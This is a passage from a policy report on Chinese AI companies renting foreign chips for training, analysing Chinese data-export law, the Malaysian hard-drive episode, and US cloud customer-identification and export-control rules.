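China's Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law govern exports of data. According to an article published by the legal directory Chambers, they set up three routes for exports above certain thresholds. The most demanding is a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. For smaller exports, a company can either sign an official standard contract with the foreign recipient and file it with the authorities, or obtain a certificate.

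The CAC relaxed the thresholds in March 2024. A company can now send ordinary personal information on fewer than 100,000 people abroad in a calendar year without an assessment, a contract or a certificate. From 100,000 people it needs a contract or a certificate, and from one million it needs an assessment. For sensitive information, such as medical records, it needs an assessment from 10,000 people. "Important data", whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public health, needs an assessment in any quantity. Once the CAC accepts an application, it has 45 working days to finish the assessment and can extend that deadline.

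| Training data | Does an export procedure apply? | What a developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Possibly, because web pages name millions of people | Download it directly to the overseas data center |
| Code and other text without personal information | No, unless it is important data | Send it |
| Chinese users' conversations | Yes, usually a security assessment | Keep them in China or anonymize them thoroughly |
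| Customer records, voices and faces | Yes, above the thresholds | Send smaller sets or apply for approval |
| Important data | Yes, always a security assessment | Keep it in China or apply for approval |

A general language model learns mostly from public text. Personal details remain personal information under Chinese law after someone publishes them, so text that the Hangzhou company scraped in China might need an assessment before it is sent abroad. But engineers can copy text straight to Malaysia from Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages on American servers. They can also bring foreign data into China, clean it and send it out again. Chen (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, lists an exemption for personal information collected abroad, as long as the company adds no domestic personal information or important data.

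Conversations with Chinese users are much harder to export. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts, so exporting the conversations of even 10,000 users could require an assessment. A company that handles personal information on more than 10 million people also has the duties that apply to important data, according to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, and ByteDance's Doubao has far more users than that. However, developers mainly use such conversations to adjust a model after its main training run, which they can do in China.

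Data law is a bigger obstacle to inference than to training. If a company served users in Shanghai from chips in Malaysia, the users' prompts would cross the border for as long as the service ran. This is another reason to train abroad and serve Chinese users from chips in China, as many developers did before the November rule.

Important data is the least predictable category, because officials have often failed to define it. In August 2024 the authorities in Beijing's free trade zone said that it includes personal information on more than 10 million people, or sensitive information on more than one million. Geopolitechs reports that they also loosened the limits on sending sensitive audio, images and text abroad for AI training, but not video. Elsewhere a company may have no standard to apply. The legal publisher Conventus Law reports that the CAC has said it will not penalize a company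 merely for failing to identify important data if no standard exists for its sector and no authority has notified it.

The authorities do enforce these laws. In September 2025 police fined Dior's Shanghai subsidiary for sending data overseas without a security assessment, a case the Chambers article calls a landmark. But personal information is much easier to recognize in a fashion company's customer records than in terabytes of mixed training files.

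### The engineers with the hard drives

Huang and Lin (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each carrying a suitcase with 15 hard drives. The drives held spreadsheets, images and video clips for training a model.

Accounts differ on how much data there was. Huang and Lin write that the drives contained 80 terabytes, which most naturally means all 60 together. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* took the figure to mean 80 terabytes per drive, or 4.8 petabytes in total. The smaller total is far more likely, because it requires only about 1.3 terabytes per drive, and the largest ordinary hard drives on sale at the time held less than 40 terabytes.

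The difference matters for judging whether the trip was necessary. On a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, the two amounts would take

4.8 petabytes: 38.4 × 10¹⁵ bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second ≈ 44 days,

80 terabytes: 640 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second ≈ 18 hours.

Transferring 80 terabytes would take months, as the engineers feared, only on a slow connection. At 100 megabits a second, it would take 74 days. A company with a fast dedicated line would have had little reason to carry the data in suitcases, especially for a text model. The 15.5 trillion tokens that Moonshot used to train K2 would fill about 62 terabytes at four bytes per token, and sending them at 10 gigabits a second would take 14 hours.

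Flying was also cheap. If each of the 300 or so rented servers had eight chips, then at $2 per chip-hour they would cost about $115,000 a day, far more than four plane tickets. But the preparation took more than eight weeks. The engineers optimized the data and adjusted the training program in advance because they expected major changes to be difficult once the data was abroad.

The account leaves open whether the export was legal under Chinese law. Huang and Lin do not name the company or say whether the files contained personal information or whether the CAC had approved the export. Chinese law applies when a company provides data overseas, so it should cover data carried on a plane as well as data sent over a network. The engineers' precautions were aimed at Malaysian customs. They spread the drives over four suitcases to look less suspicious, after carrying them all in one piece of luggage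 the year before.

### Beijing's rules on chips and models

Chinese officials have pressed companies to stop using foreign chips, but mostly inside China. In August 2025 they asked companies to halt new orders of Nvidia's AI chips, according to Reuters. A month later the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) told companies to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip that can also run AI (*Bloomberg's China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses*, 2025).

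By November, China had barred state-funded data centers from using foreign chips and ordered projects less than 30 percent complete to remove them or cancel the purchases (investingLive, *China bans foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres*, 2025). Regulators also reportedly forbade ByteDance to install Nvidia chips in new data centers (IBTimes UK, *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia*).

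If anything, these measures made renting abroad more attractive. A ByteDance engineer who could not get Nvidia chips in a new Chinese data center could still use them remotely in Malaysia. Guangdong officials reportedly visited Tencent before Oracle canceled its lease, which is the clearest sign of official pressure against an overseas rental.

Beijing has worried more about AI technology and engineers leaving for good. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a startup with Chinese founders, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). New rules in June restricted "Singapore-washing", in which a Chinese startup moves its staff and operations to Singapore. The Jerusalem Post quotes a ban on using staff trips to transfer technology and related data that companies are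 not allowed to export. The Nation Thailand describes a broader rule requiring companies in sensitive industries to get approval to send technical staff to work abroad. If that description is right, the four engineers might need permission for the same trip today, even if their data were legal to export.

In October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026). Companies could comment until November 15 but had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately.

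A commerce ministry spokesperson said in Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that the main test under China's draft technology export rules is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export, but selling foreigners access to its answers does not. In an article carried by Wallstreetcn, Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state media, said the draft would ban exports of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class, and restrict exports of those trained on "important data". Its technical thresholds include 10²⁶ operations and 2 trillion parameters. Moonshot's K3 exceeds the parameter threshold, but companies that publish their models would get automatic licenses.

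The draft is less clear about training on rented chips. The spokesperson promised automatic licenses for technology exports to computing centers that Chinese companies build and run themselves abroad, but did not mention rented ones. If the Hangzhou company uploads its code to rented servers and remains the only user, it arguably transfers nothing to the servers' owner. But companies must also register when they license listed Chinese technology for use abroad. That might include a parent company letting its Malaysian subsidiary use its training methods.

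### The risk of losing access

A company that trains abroad also has to consider the risk of losing access to the chips partway through, because the US government can act suddenly. The Straits Times reports that in June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, and that Anthropic shut the models off for everyone because it could not verify nationality in real time. That order concerned models, but the November rule on chips also took effect within days of its release.

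A company that loses access to an overseas data center can still save its model if it has several hours' warning. If a checkpoint for a model of K3's size takes up 40 terabytes, the company can copy it over a 10-gigabit line in about nine hours. But it can still lose months of time, because it needs another large cluster to resume training, and if it can find only Huawei chips, its engineers have to rework their code first. It may also have trouble recovering rent it has paid in advance.

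Host governments may also investigate. Malaysia began checking the reports about the hard drives within a week, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025). Huang and Lin report that Singapore had already accused three people of lying about where Nvidia servers would end up. Its authorities said they had no legal duty to enforce other countries' export controls, but would not condone companies using their ties to Singapore to avoid them.

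Beijing could also order a company to move its work to domestic chips. Such an order would probably become easier to enforce as Chinese developers gain experience with those chips. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes developers that have reorganized around scarce computing power and spend engineering time adapting their models to Chinese chips.

The threat of new American rules made some investors hurry. Adam Ooi, a director at a Malaysian family office, put $5 million into a fund that bought AI servers to lease to customers in China and elsewhere. Ooi told the Wall Street Journal that the fund had urged investors to "move fast before the rules tighten up". Malaysia imported $3.4 billion of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan in March and April 2025, more than in all of 2024. Many of those chips may have been for other customers, but the threat clearly did not stop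 companies from building data centers.

### How much the limits have mattered

Companies have adapted to American scrutiny partly by changing which company signs the contract. The engineers' employer first rented through a Singaporean subsidiary. In late 2024, as Nvidia and its sellers began checking customers more strictly, the data center asked the employer to use a Malaysian company instead. The employer then registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent.

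A foreign subsidiary is less useful for getting around Chinese data law, because sending it Chinese users' data still counts as an export. It helps only with data it collects abroad itself. Otherwise, the practical approach is to do the main training run overseas on public text and save user data for later work in China.

This division seems to have left companies plenty of room to train abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance, which both reportedly trained their latest models in Southeast Asia, hold vast amounts of personal information and have a lot to lose by angering Beijing. If Chinese data law severely limited training abroad, they should have been among the first to keep their training in China.

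The volume of rentals, somewhere between several hundred thousand and a million H100-equivalents, also shows that Chinese restrictions left room for rentals on a scale that worried Washington. Moonshot, for example, gave up its Indonesian deal only after BIS announced the November rule. But the volume cannot show how much more companies would have rented under looser Chinese rules, or whether some of them exported data illegally.

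## Whether a provider can know who is using its chips

The Malaysian data center that rented servers to the four engineers' employer knew who its customer was, because it had asked for the switch to a Malaysian company. Someone further up the supply chain, such as a server seller checking on the data center's customers, would have found only a local firm with local directors. Licensing and supervision both depend on someone identifying the customer and passing the name on, and either of those steps can fail even if the other works.

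Before November 2026, most large Chinese tenants had little reason to hide their identities. A data center executive in Singapore called leasing from a non-Chinese operator "an obvious choice" for them, according to TechSpot. Past rentals are therefore a poor guide to how well identity checks would work on customers who expect to be refused under their real names.

### Where the customer drops out of view

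BIS learned from public comments in 2021 that American cloud companies collect no standard set of information before they open an account, although most ask for an email address and a payment method. Even these details may be enough to identify a customer who buys directly, but each intermediary removes some of the information.

| Link in the chain | What the seller can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
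|---|---|---|
| Authorized reseller | The reseller's payments, the chips and hours its customers use, and the internet addresses that connect | The end customer's name, unless the contract requires it |
| Sub-reseller, which buys from the first reseller | One business customer with a mixed pattern of use | Whether that customer is reselling, and to whom |
| Foreign subsidiary | A registered company with a local address and bank account | Who ultimately owns it and directs its engineers |
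| Online marketplace, where chip owners offer spare capacity | The chip owner sees how hard its chips are working; the marketplace sees an email address, a payment and an internet address | Whether the account holder is the person using the chips |
| Platform inside China that rents out chips it holds | Nothing after the original sale | Every later user |

The last column also applies to nominee accounts, which one person opens for another to use. An internet address is only a partial check on them because it shows where a connection enters the provider's network, and a multinational company may route its staff's traffic through another country for ordinary reasons. Usage reveals more about the work than about the customer. For example, hundreds of linked chips running day and night for weeks suggest a training run.

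Most of these links appear in documented cases. Chinese universities bought access to Amazon's cloud through resellers, Alibaba dealt with Megaspeed through Apex, and Moonshot reportedly rented servers inside China from a drone distributor. Marketplaces are the least documented, and they suit large training runs poorly because they often offer chips in small, separate groups.

### iFlytek, SenseTime and AI-Galaxy

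Gupta and colleagues go further than their source in saying that iFlytek and SenseTime both used AI-Galaxy's chips. The 2023 Financial Times report they cite, as quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls*, does not link either company to AI-Galaxy. Two employees said that iFlytek was renting A100s, but did not name the provider. Three senior SenseTime employees said that their company had bought, rather than rented, banned components through intermediaries. The report mentions AI-Galaxy separately, as an example of a company that rented out such chips. Techzine's *Chinese AI companies avoid US sanctions by using cloud services* also describes the three companies separately.

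AI-Galaxy is an example of the last link in the table. Former employees of Nvidia and Alibaba's cloud business founded it in Shanghai, and it charged $10 an hour for a server with eight A100s. It had bought the chips before the ban, according to *Loopholes Help Chinese Companies Get US Chips*, so no American seller had any further part in the business. Chinese data centers later charged about $6 an hour for the same kind of server, compared with about $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. Requiring foreign cloud companies to check their customers could not cover these rentals.

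iFlytek had been on the Entity List since 2019, so a provider could have recognized its name. Lists work less well against companies that change their names, as the think tank CSIS points out in *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*. CSIS nevertheless preferred licensing particular customers to licensing particular uses, because the second approach depends on the provider's judgment and the customer's honesty.

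### The 2024 proposal

The Commerce Department proposal *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (BIS, January 2024) set out how American cloud companies should verify their foreign customers. Each company would have to write and follow a customer identification program, under which it would collect every applicant's name, address, email address, phone number, source of payment and internet addresses. For foreign applicants, it would have to verify enough of this information to form a "reasonable belief" about who they were.

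The company would also have to identify the customer's beneficial owners, meaning the people who owned at least 25 percent of the customer or had substantial control over it. It would have to keep its records for two years after the customer last used the account or closed it. Each year it would have to tell the department how often it had been unable to verify a foreign customer.

Foreign resellers would have to meet the same standard. If an American company had evidence that a reseller was not meeting it, the company would have 30 days to end the relationship. The company would also report any foreign customer whose purchase could let it train a large model that might be used for hacking, and collect such reports from its resellers.

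This would have covered the reseller links in the table but not the Singaporean owner of chips in Malaysia, because the duties applied to American providers. BIS also excluded those providers' foreign subsidiaries. It postponed the technical details of which training runs providers would have to report, but the executive order behind this duty had set a high provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations, five times the estimate for Moonshot's K3.

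BIS based the proposal on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions, which gives the president extra powers over foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. The emergency in this case was hacking from abroad. But Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo explained the proposal in terms of chips, asking what good it did to deny China computing power if Chinese developers could "use our cloud to train their models", according to ITPro's *US proposes new ‘know-your-customer’ restrictions on cloud providers*. The department was using a measure against hackers partly to support the chip controls, and many of the objections follow from that.

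### Objections and fate

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting and cloud companies, objected that the definition of infrastructure as a service was vague enough to include blog hosting. It also doubted that the emergency law allowed the department to regulate dealings between Americans or the transmission of information. It cited a presidential advisory committee's finding that identity checks would probably not reduce abuse by foreign hackers.

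That finding is less relevant to chip rental. BIS had noted that hackers rent servers and quickly switch to others, but a developer that needs thousands of linked chips for months has far fewer providers to choose from.

The think tank ITIF complained in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the government had published little about the threat or how the proposal would reduce it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) thought that good security practices would work better than identity checks. It also asked the department to split the proposal in two, because the proposal carried out two executive orders.

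The Chamber's request looks sensible in retrospect. An order from January 2021 covers identity checks, and one from October 2023 added the training reports and the duties for foreign resellers. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office. A presidential notice in the Federal Register (2026) that extended the hacking emergency in March 2026 still lists the 2021 order. The department therefore still has a basis for identity checks, but it has lost the order that supported the parts most relevant to AI. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, lists the proposal as not enacted, and no final rule seems to have followed.

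### Checks that come with the chips

BIS has since made customer checks a condition of chip licenses. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that under the January 2026 BIS rule on H200 sales, the Chinese buyer must screen its own remote users. The exporter must also give BIS a list of the remote users who are Chinese.

The exporter can usually get these names only from the buyer, and the list reflects plans at the time of the application. A customer that arrives six months later through a reseller would not be on it. BIS promises to check the exporter's statements routinely, but it has to do so from another country.

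A supplier that notices a red flag must also investigate and ask about the customer. If the answers don't settle the matter, it should ask BIS for an opinion or apply for a license, as BIS (2025) explains in a rule on chip factories. A supplier that deliberately ignores the facts can be liable.

The affiliates rule, which BIS has suspended, included a red flag for unclear ownership. If a supplier had reason to think that a listed company owned part of its customer but could not find out how much, it had to resolve the doubt or get a license, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List*. The red flag did not cover a Chinese parent that was on no list.

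BIS had found that customers could misstate how powerful their chip designs were, so its rule on chip factories relies on facts that manufacturers can verify, such as the number of transistors. The rule also presumes that certain advanced chips are restricted unless the manufacturer can show otherwise, for example by showing that an approved company designed them. A similar rule for cloud companies could start with the number of linked chips and presume that a large customer is restricted until it proves who owns it.

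### A shell company orders 2,000 chips

Suppose a new company in Singapore asks a data center owner in Johor for 2,000 H100s for a year. It does not mention that its parent is a developer in Hangzhou. At late-November 2026 prices, the order is worth about $52 million. The chips have a total TPP of about 32 million, well above the November threshold. At 40 percent utilization, they could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in the year, slightly more than the estimate for K3.

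The provider should start by checking who holds the customer's shares. Singapore's company register lists directors and shareholders, so a search would reveal a parent that holds the shares directly. If the shareholder is a company in a country with a closed register, the provider has to rely on documents from the customer. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to look for the ultimate beneficial owners wherever the customer operates.

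A 25 percent ownership test could miss the parent even if every document were genuine. Five investors with 20 percent each would all fall below it. The chip controls depend on where the group has its headquarters, which a list of individual owners doesn't show. The data center owner would have to ask separately where the senior managers work and who appoints them.

Questions about money are harder to evade. A new company without customers cannot pay $52 million by itself, so to be sure of its rent, the data center owner would normally ask for audited accounts, a large deposit or a guarantee from a richer company. Tracing the deposit or the guarantor would probably lead to the parent in Hangzhou. But if an outside lender supplied the money, the owner might find only the lender, because it would not see what the parent had promised in return.

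The provider could next check who will run the servers. Employment contracts would show whether the Singaporean company has any engineers, and a visit to its office would help. The company would need to explain an office with two employees, like the one reporters found at Megaspeed. Logins from Hangzhou would also be a warning sign, although a genuine Singaporean company may employ contractors in China.

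The answers about purpose would be the hardest to verify, and no document can prove where the finished model weights will go. If the company said it was training a customer-service model for Southeast Asian banks, the data center owner could ask to speak to the banks but could not see the training data. If the company said it was a cloud business with its own customers, the owner would have to ask for their names and investigate them in turn.

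A careful data center owner could probably identify the parent company by tracing payments or share ownership, without learning what the chips were used for. But the owner earns $52 million if it accepts the order. The data center that suggested a Malaysian company to the engineers' employer already knew who its customer was.

### How far the banking comparison holds

Egan and Heim took the idea of KYC checks from banking, where the law has required them for decades. Shell companies and intermediaries also make it hard for banks to know who their customers are, and the checks are slow. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cites a 2022 survey in which banks spent 31 to 210 days and $500 to $4,500 on a single review. Fenergo, the company behind the survey, sells software for such reviews, so it has an interest in showing that they are burdensome.

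Even well-established customer checks can fail. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to US charges over its anti-money-laundering controls and agreed to pay about $3 billion, after criminal networks moved hundreds of millions of dollars through its accounts. Ownership records are also incomplete. In 2026 the US Treasury's financial crimes office finalized a rule on company ownership reports, which American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* (2026) describes as one of the more significant deregulatory measures of Trump's term.

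Cloud companies have some advantages over banks in finding out who their customers are. A training cluster stays in one building for months, which gives investigators time, whereas a payment can pass through several banks in a day. Far fewer customers rent thousands of linked chips than hold bank accounts, so a reviewer could spend weeks on each one.

In other ways, cloud companies are worse off than banks. Banks see the amount, sender and recipient of each payment, while a provider of bare-metal servers does not see what the customer is running. Most countries legally require banks to check their customers, but many cloud companies have had no such duty. A government can freeze money that is still in an account, but it cannot recover a model that the customer has already downloaded.

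### Large clusters and small accounts

Checking customers adds proportionally more to the cost of small rentals than large ones. BIS estimated in 2024 that checking a new account would take about 20 minutes and cost $39, for an industry total of between $78,000 and $71.5 million a year, depending on how many companies and accounts the rule covered. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought the estimate far too low. But even a $4,500 review, at the top of the banks' range, would add less than 0.01% to the cost of the shell company's order. A student who rents one H100 for four hours pays about $12, so a $39 check would cost about three times as much as the rental.

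Verifying customers also raises privacy concerns. The 2024 proposal required verification only for foreigners, but the coalition argued that a provider cannot tell who is foreign without checking everyone, including Americans. BIS did drop the idea of collecting national identification numbers, which it considered unnecessary and too burdensome. Under Egan and Heim's threshold, only the largest users would face detailed questions. Companies above the threshold would lose some confidentiality, but they already disclose a good deal to landlords and lenders.

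Large training clusters are also physically easier to notice. Two thousand H100s normally fill 250 servers, which someone has to connect to one fast network. If the shell company divided its order among four accounts of 500 chips, each would be below the November threshold of about 758. But to train one model, the chips in all four accounts would have to exchange data constantly, and whoever runs the network could see that the accounts were connected. Renting from four different providers would hide this from each of them but would make training much slower.

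Experiments and inference do not need those connections. A company could run them on 250 single-server accounts with different sellers, and each account would look like it belonged to an ordinary small business. Managing the accounts would be a nuisance, and the company might pay more per hour. Sellers could detect this only by comparing customer records, which would mean collecting and sharing information about many customers who have nothing to do with China.

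## Whether existing end-use and US-person rules were enough

A provider that knows who its customer is may still not know what the customer's model is for. Before November 2026, the model's purpose often determined whether a provider needed a license, because the export rules best suited to cloud services covered only particular uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction. Opponents of new controls argued that the existing rules already dealt with the dangerous cases.

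BIS had asked in October 2023 whether it should regulate cloud access. SIIA (2024), a software industry group, answered that regulations were already in place or on the way, and that overlapping rules would probably undermine American leadership. CSET, the Georgetown research center, also advised against controls on what American cloud companies sell to Chinese customers. It was most worried about Chinese cloud companies running their own data centers abroad, which the new headquarters test already covered. It also thought few Chinese organizations were seeking restricted chips through American providers. That view looks less convincing after the reports about Oracle's dealings with ByteDance and Tencent.

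Baker McKenzie, by contrast, described cloud access at the time as a topic that BIS's rules had not fully addressed.

### What Americans may not support

The existing rule that came closest to covering cloud services is section 744.6 of the EAR. It is a US-person control, which restricts what Americans may do even when no controlled item moves. Under the text in eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, the government's online edition of the regulation, an American needs a license to "support" any of the following:

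- nuclear explosives, in all but a list of exempt countries;
- missiles, in China and certain other countries;
- chemical or biological weapons, anywhere;
- complete plants for making chemical-weapon ingredients, outside a group of partner countries;
- military intelligence, in China, Russia and several other countries.

Most of the definition of support covers moving goods, but it also includes performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the American knows may assist or benefit one of these uses or users. Renting out a server is a service under a contract, so it can count as support even if the customer never receives a chip.

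BIS can regulate such services under the president's separate power over certain activities of Americans. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) used that power to add military intelligence to the rule. BSA (2023), another software industry group, reminded BIS that it had never treated cloud computing as an export. This did not contradict SIIA's claim, because the US-person control does not require an export.

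Suppose an American cloud company rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to a customer whose contract says its AI model will sort intercepted radio signals for Chinese military intelligence. The cloud company would need a license, which BIS would presumptively deny. Financing or negotiating the rental also counts as support, so an American bank that lent money for it, knowing its purpose, would need a license too.

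The US-person rule doesn't apply to a Singaporean company that owns chips in Malaysia, because the company is not a US person. It does apply to an American engineer who works for that company, wherever the engineer lives. It also covers an American cloud company's foreign branches, but generally not its separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries.

The only military users the rule covers are military-intelligence users, defined as intelligence or reconnaissance organizations of a country's armed forces or national guard, which leaves out most of the Chinese military. In July 2024, BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed extending the rule to military users in general, military production and other intelligence agencies, using authority Congress had added in 2022. But in August 2026 the rule still covered only military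 intelligence.

BIS can also act more quickly by notifying Americans, publicly or individually, that they need a license for an activity because it "could involve" support for a covered use. It did this publicly in October 2022 for work on advanced chip factories in China. BIS could probably have issued a similar notice about large training runs, since the 2022 notice covered commercial factories that were not themselves weapons programs. The August 2026 text contains no such notice, although BIS may have sent some privately.

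### Supercomputers in China

Section 744.23 also covers foreign companies, because it controls goods under US jurisdiction no matter who supplies them. BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* requires a supplier to get a license for certain chips and computers if it knows they will help build, run or repair a supercomputer "located in or destined to" Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The controlled goods include some ordinary chips that would not otherwise need a license.

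The EAR define a supercomputer as a system that can do at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, in a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. About 1,500 H100s reach the 64-bit threshold at Nvidia's fastest advertised rate. A cluster of 10,000 H100s in Johor could easily be powerful enough, but this part of the rule would not apply because the cluster is in Malaysia, even if every user logged in from China.

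BIS was worried about machines inside China when it wrote this control. It explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that delaying the 2022 rule by six months would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for future supercomputers. The 2023 rule extended the control from China and Macau to all arms-embargoed countries, which still did not include Malaysia or Singapore.

BIS had thought about some data centers abroad, though. The headquarters test, in another part of section 744.23, uses the example of a Chinese cloud provider outside China, the case CSET considered solved.

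### Two lists with different effects

The Entity List controls shipments of items. Under BIS's letters on cloud computing, a company that only rents servers does not receive an item, so listing the company did not by itself stop a provider from selling it cloud time.

BIS's licensing policy suggests that the Entity List did not stop listed companies from renting chips. The January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires Chinese buyers of H200-class chips to prevent remote access by "prohibited part 744 parties", which include companies on the Entity List. BIS would have had less reason to require this if the list already blocked such access.

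The Treasury Department's blocking sanctions do cover services. When Treasury puts a company on its list of Specially Designated Nationals, Americans must freeze any of its property they hold, and generally may not give it money, goods or services without permission. The same restrictions apply to any business at least half owned by blocked parties, counting their stakes together. An American provider therefore could not rent servers to a blocked company without permission, whatever the servers were for.

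Most of these bans do not directly apply to a Malaysian provider. But it can break US law if it causes an American to violate them, for example by having an American bank process the rent payments. Treasury can also block a foreign company for helping one already on the list. Under the EAR, according to BIS's *Control Policy*, suppliers also need authorization to ship items when a company blocked under certain sanctions programs is a party to the transaction.

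Some Treasury lists are much less restrictive. Since 2021, SenseTime has been on one that stops Americans from trading its shares but not from selling it cloud time. Blocking a company the size of Alibaba would have cut off its access to American cloud companies, but would also have frozen its assets and stopped most of its other business with Americans.

### The May 2025 statement

BIS came closest to applying the older rules to AI training in a policy statement of May 13, 2025. BIS (2025) called it an update to its earlier advisory opinions. It said that access to advanced chips for training AI models "has the potential to enable" military-intelligence and weapons uses in arms-embargoed countries. It then listed three activities that may need a license:

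- supplying chips to anyone, including a foreign cloud provider, with knowledge that the provider will use them to train models for a company headquartered in China;
- transferring chips that a provider already has, with knowledge that the "transferee" will use them for such training;
- providing support or services as an American, with knowledge that they will be used for such training or may assist it.

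In all three cases, the party must also know that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS stated this condition only in the sentence before the list, so the list on its own seems to require a license for every model trained for a Chinese company, which would have been a much larger change.

Two law firms thought even the narrower reading gave providers more compliance work. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* treats model training for a Chinese customer as a red flag that calls for investigation. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* warns that the statement put cloud providers on notice, which might let BIS attribute knowledge to them in some cases.

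For a Malaysian provider, the most relevant activity is transferring chips that are already installed. But the word "transferee" suggests that someone else takes over the chips. If the provider keeps them and the customer only logs in, the provider could reasonably argue that it has not transferred them.

The statement also covers only training, but an American who runs a finished model for a military intelligence agency would still need a license under section 744.6, which covers any service.

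BIS warned foreign providers that it might add them to the Entity List, even if they had not broken the EAR, for training models for Chinese companies when those models could support weapons programs or military intelligence. A provider that needs new Nvidia chips every year has good reason to take that warning seriously.

### Three customers

Suppose three Chinese customers each want to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia in June 2026. The first is a university laboratory with military contracts to predict when army trucks will break down. The second is the Hangzhou company, which is training a commercial chatbot. The third is on the Entity List and sells facial recognition systems to the police. The university and the chatbot company are not on any list, and Treasury has not blocked any of the three. The chips are already installed, and the provider sends the customers no software or equipment.

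| Customer | Does an American provider need a license? | Does a Malaysian provider need one? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| University laboratory with army contracts | No, unless it knows the work is for military intelligence or a covered weapon | No, unless it knows this and the rental counts as a transfer of the chips | Which part of the military the work is for |
| Commercial chatbot company | No | No | The provider knows of no covered use |
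| Listed surveillance company | No, for access alone | No, for access alone | The customer receives no item |

The laboratory's work is military, but repairing trucks is not a covered use. If the laboratory took a contract from a military intelligence unit to label satellite images, an American provider that knew about it would need a license. Under BIS's 2024 proposal, the truck contract might also have required one.

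The chatbot company can train as large a model as it likes. If it publishes the weights, a military intelligence agency can download them, and the model "may assist or benefit" that agency in the ordinary sense of the words. BIS could argue that the provider should have expected this. But the same argument would apply to almost any useful published model, and BIS did not go that far in its 2025 statement.

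The Entity List did little to restrict rentals to the surveillance company. Either provider would need a license to send it even one server, but could rent it a thousand chips without one. Section 744.6 does not cover police surveillance either. If Treasury blocked the company, the American provider would have to stop serving it. Both providers might also need a license if they ordered new chips specifically for this customer, because BIS could argue that the listed company is the chips' real end user.

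### Proving what the provider knew

The EAR's definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, not just certainty. BIS can infer that awareness if a company deliberately ignores or avoids the facts. In *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, the law firm Hughes Hubbard expected BIS to use this lower standard more often.

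This standard is still hard to meet when the customer is training a general-purpose model. BIS would have to show that the model was for a covered use or user, and that the provider knew this or was aware of a high probability of it during the rental. A model that will summarize intercepted messages may train on the same public text as one that will answer customer complaints. The developer may not have decided who will use the model, and a military agency may first ask for it a year after the rental ends.

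Knowing that some Chinese developers work for the military does not solve the problem. Suppose 1 in 20 of the Chinese companies that rent large clusters will supply military intelligence, and an American provider has 20 such customers. If the customers are independent of each other, the chance that at least one of them is a supplier is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent.

The provider is therefore probably serving military intelligence, but the chance for any particular customer is only 5 percent, which is hard to call a high probability. The 5 percent figure is invented, and nobody has published a good estimate. The Georgetown study of Chinese military contracts does not show what share of civilian companies are military suppliers, so it does not provide one.

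BIS would have a better case if the provider had a document that stated the purpose, such as a contract, an email from the customer or a salesperson's notes. The purpose is also easier to recognize when a customer asks for help with specialized work, such as setting up software to simulate warheads, than when it rents bare servers and installs everything itself. The rule therefore works best against customers who are careless or need help, whereas large AI developers are usually careful and can do the work themselves.

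BIS does not appear to have used these rules to penalize any cloud provider for renting chips to a Chinese developer. The Megaspeed investigation is the closest case, but it concerns whether chips were smuggled into China, which investigators can check without knowing what anyone trained on them.

The US government has punished companies for providing cloud access when the violation depended on where the customer was. In 2021 the German software company SAP agreed to pay more than $8 million for violating US restrictions on Iran, including by letting people there use its cloud services. Prosecutors did not have to prove what those people used the services for.

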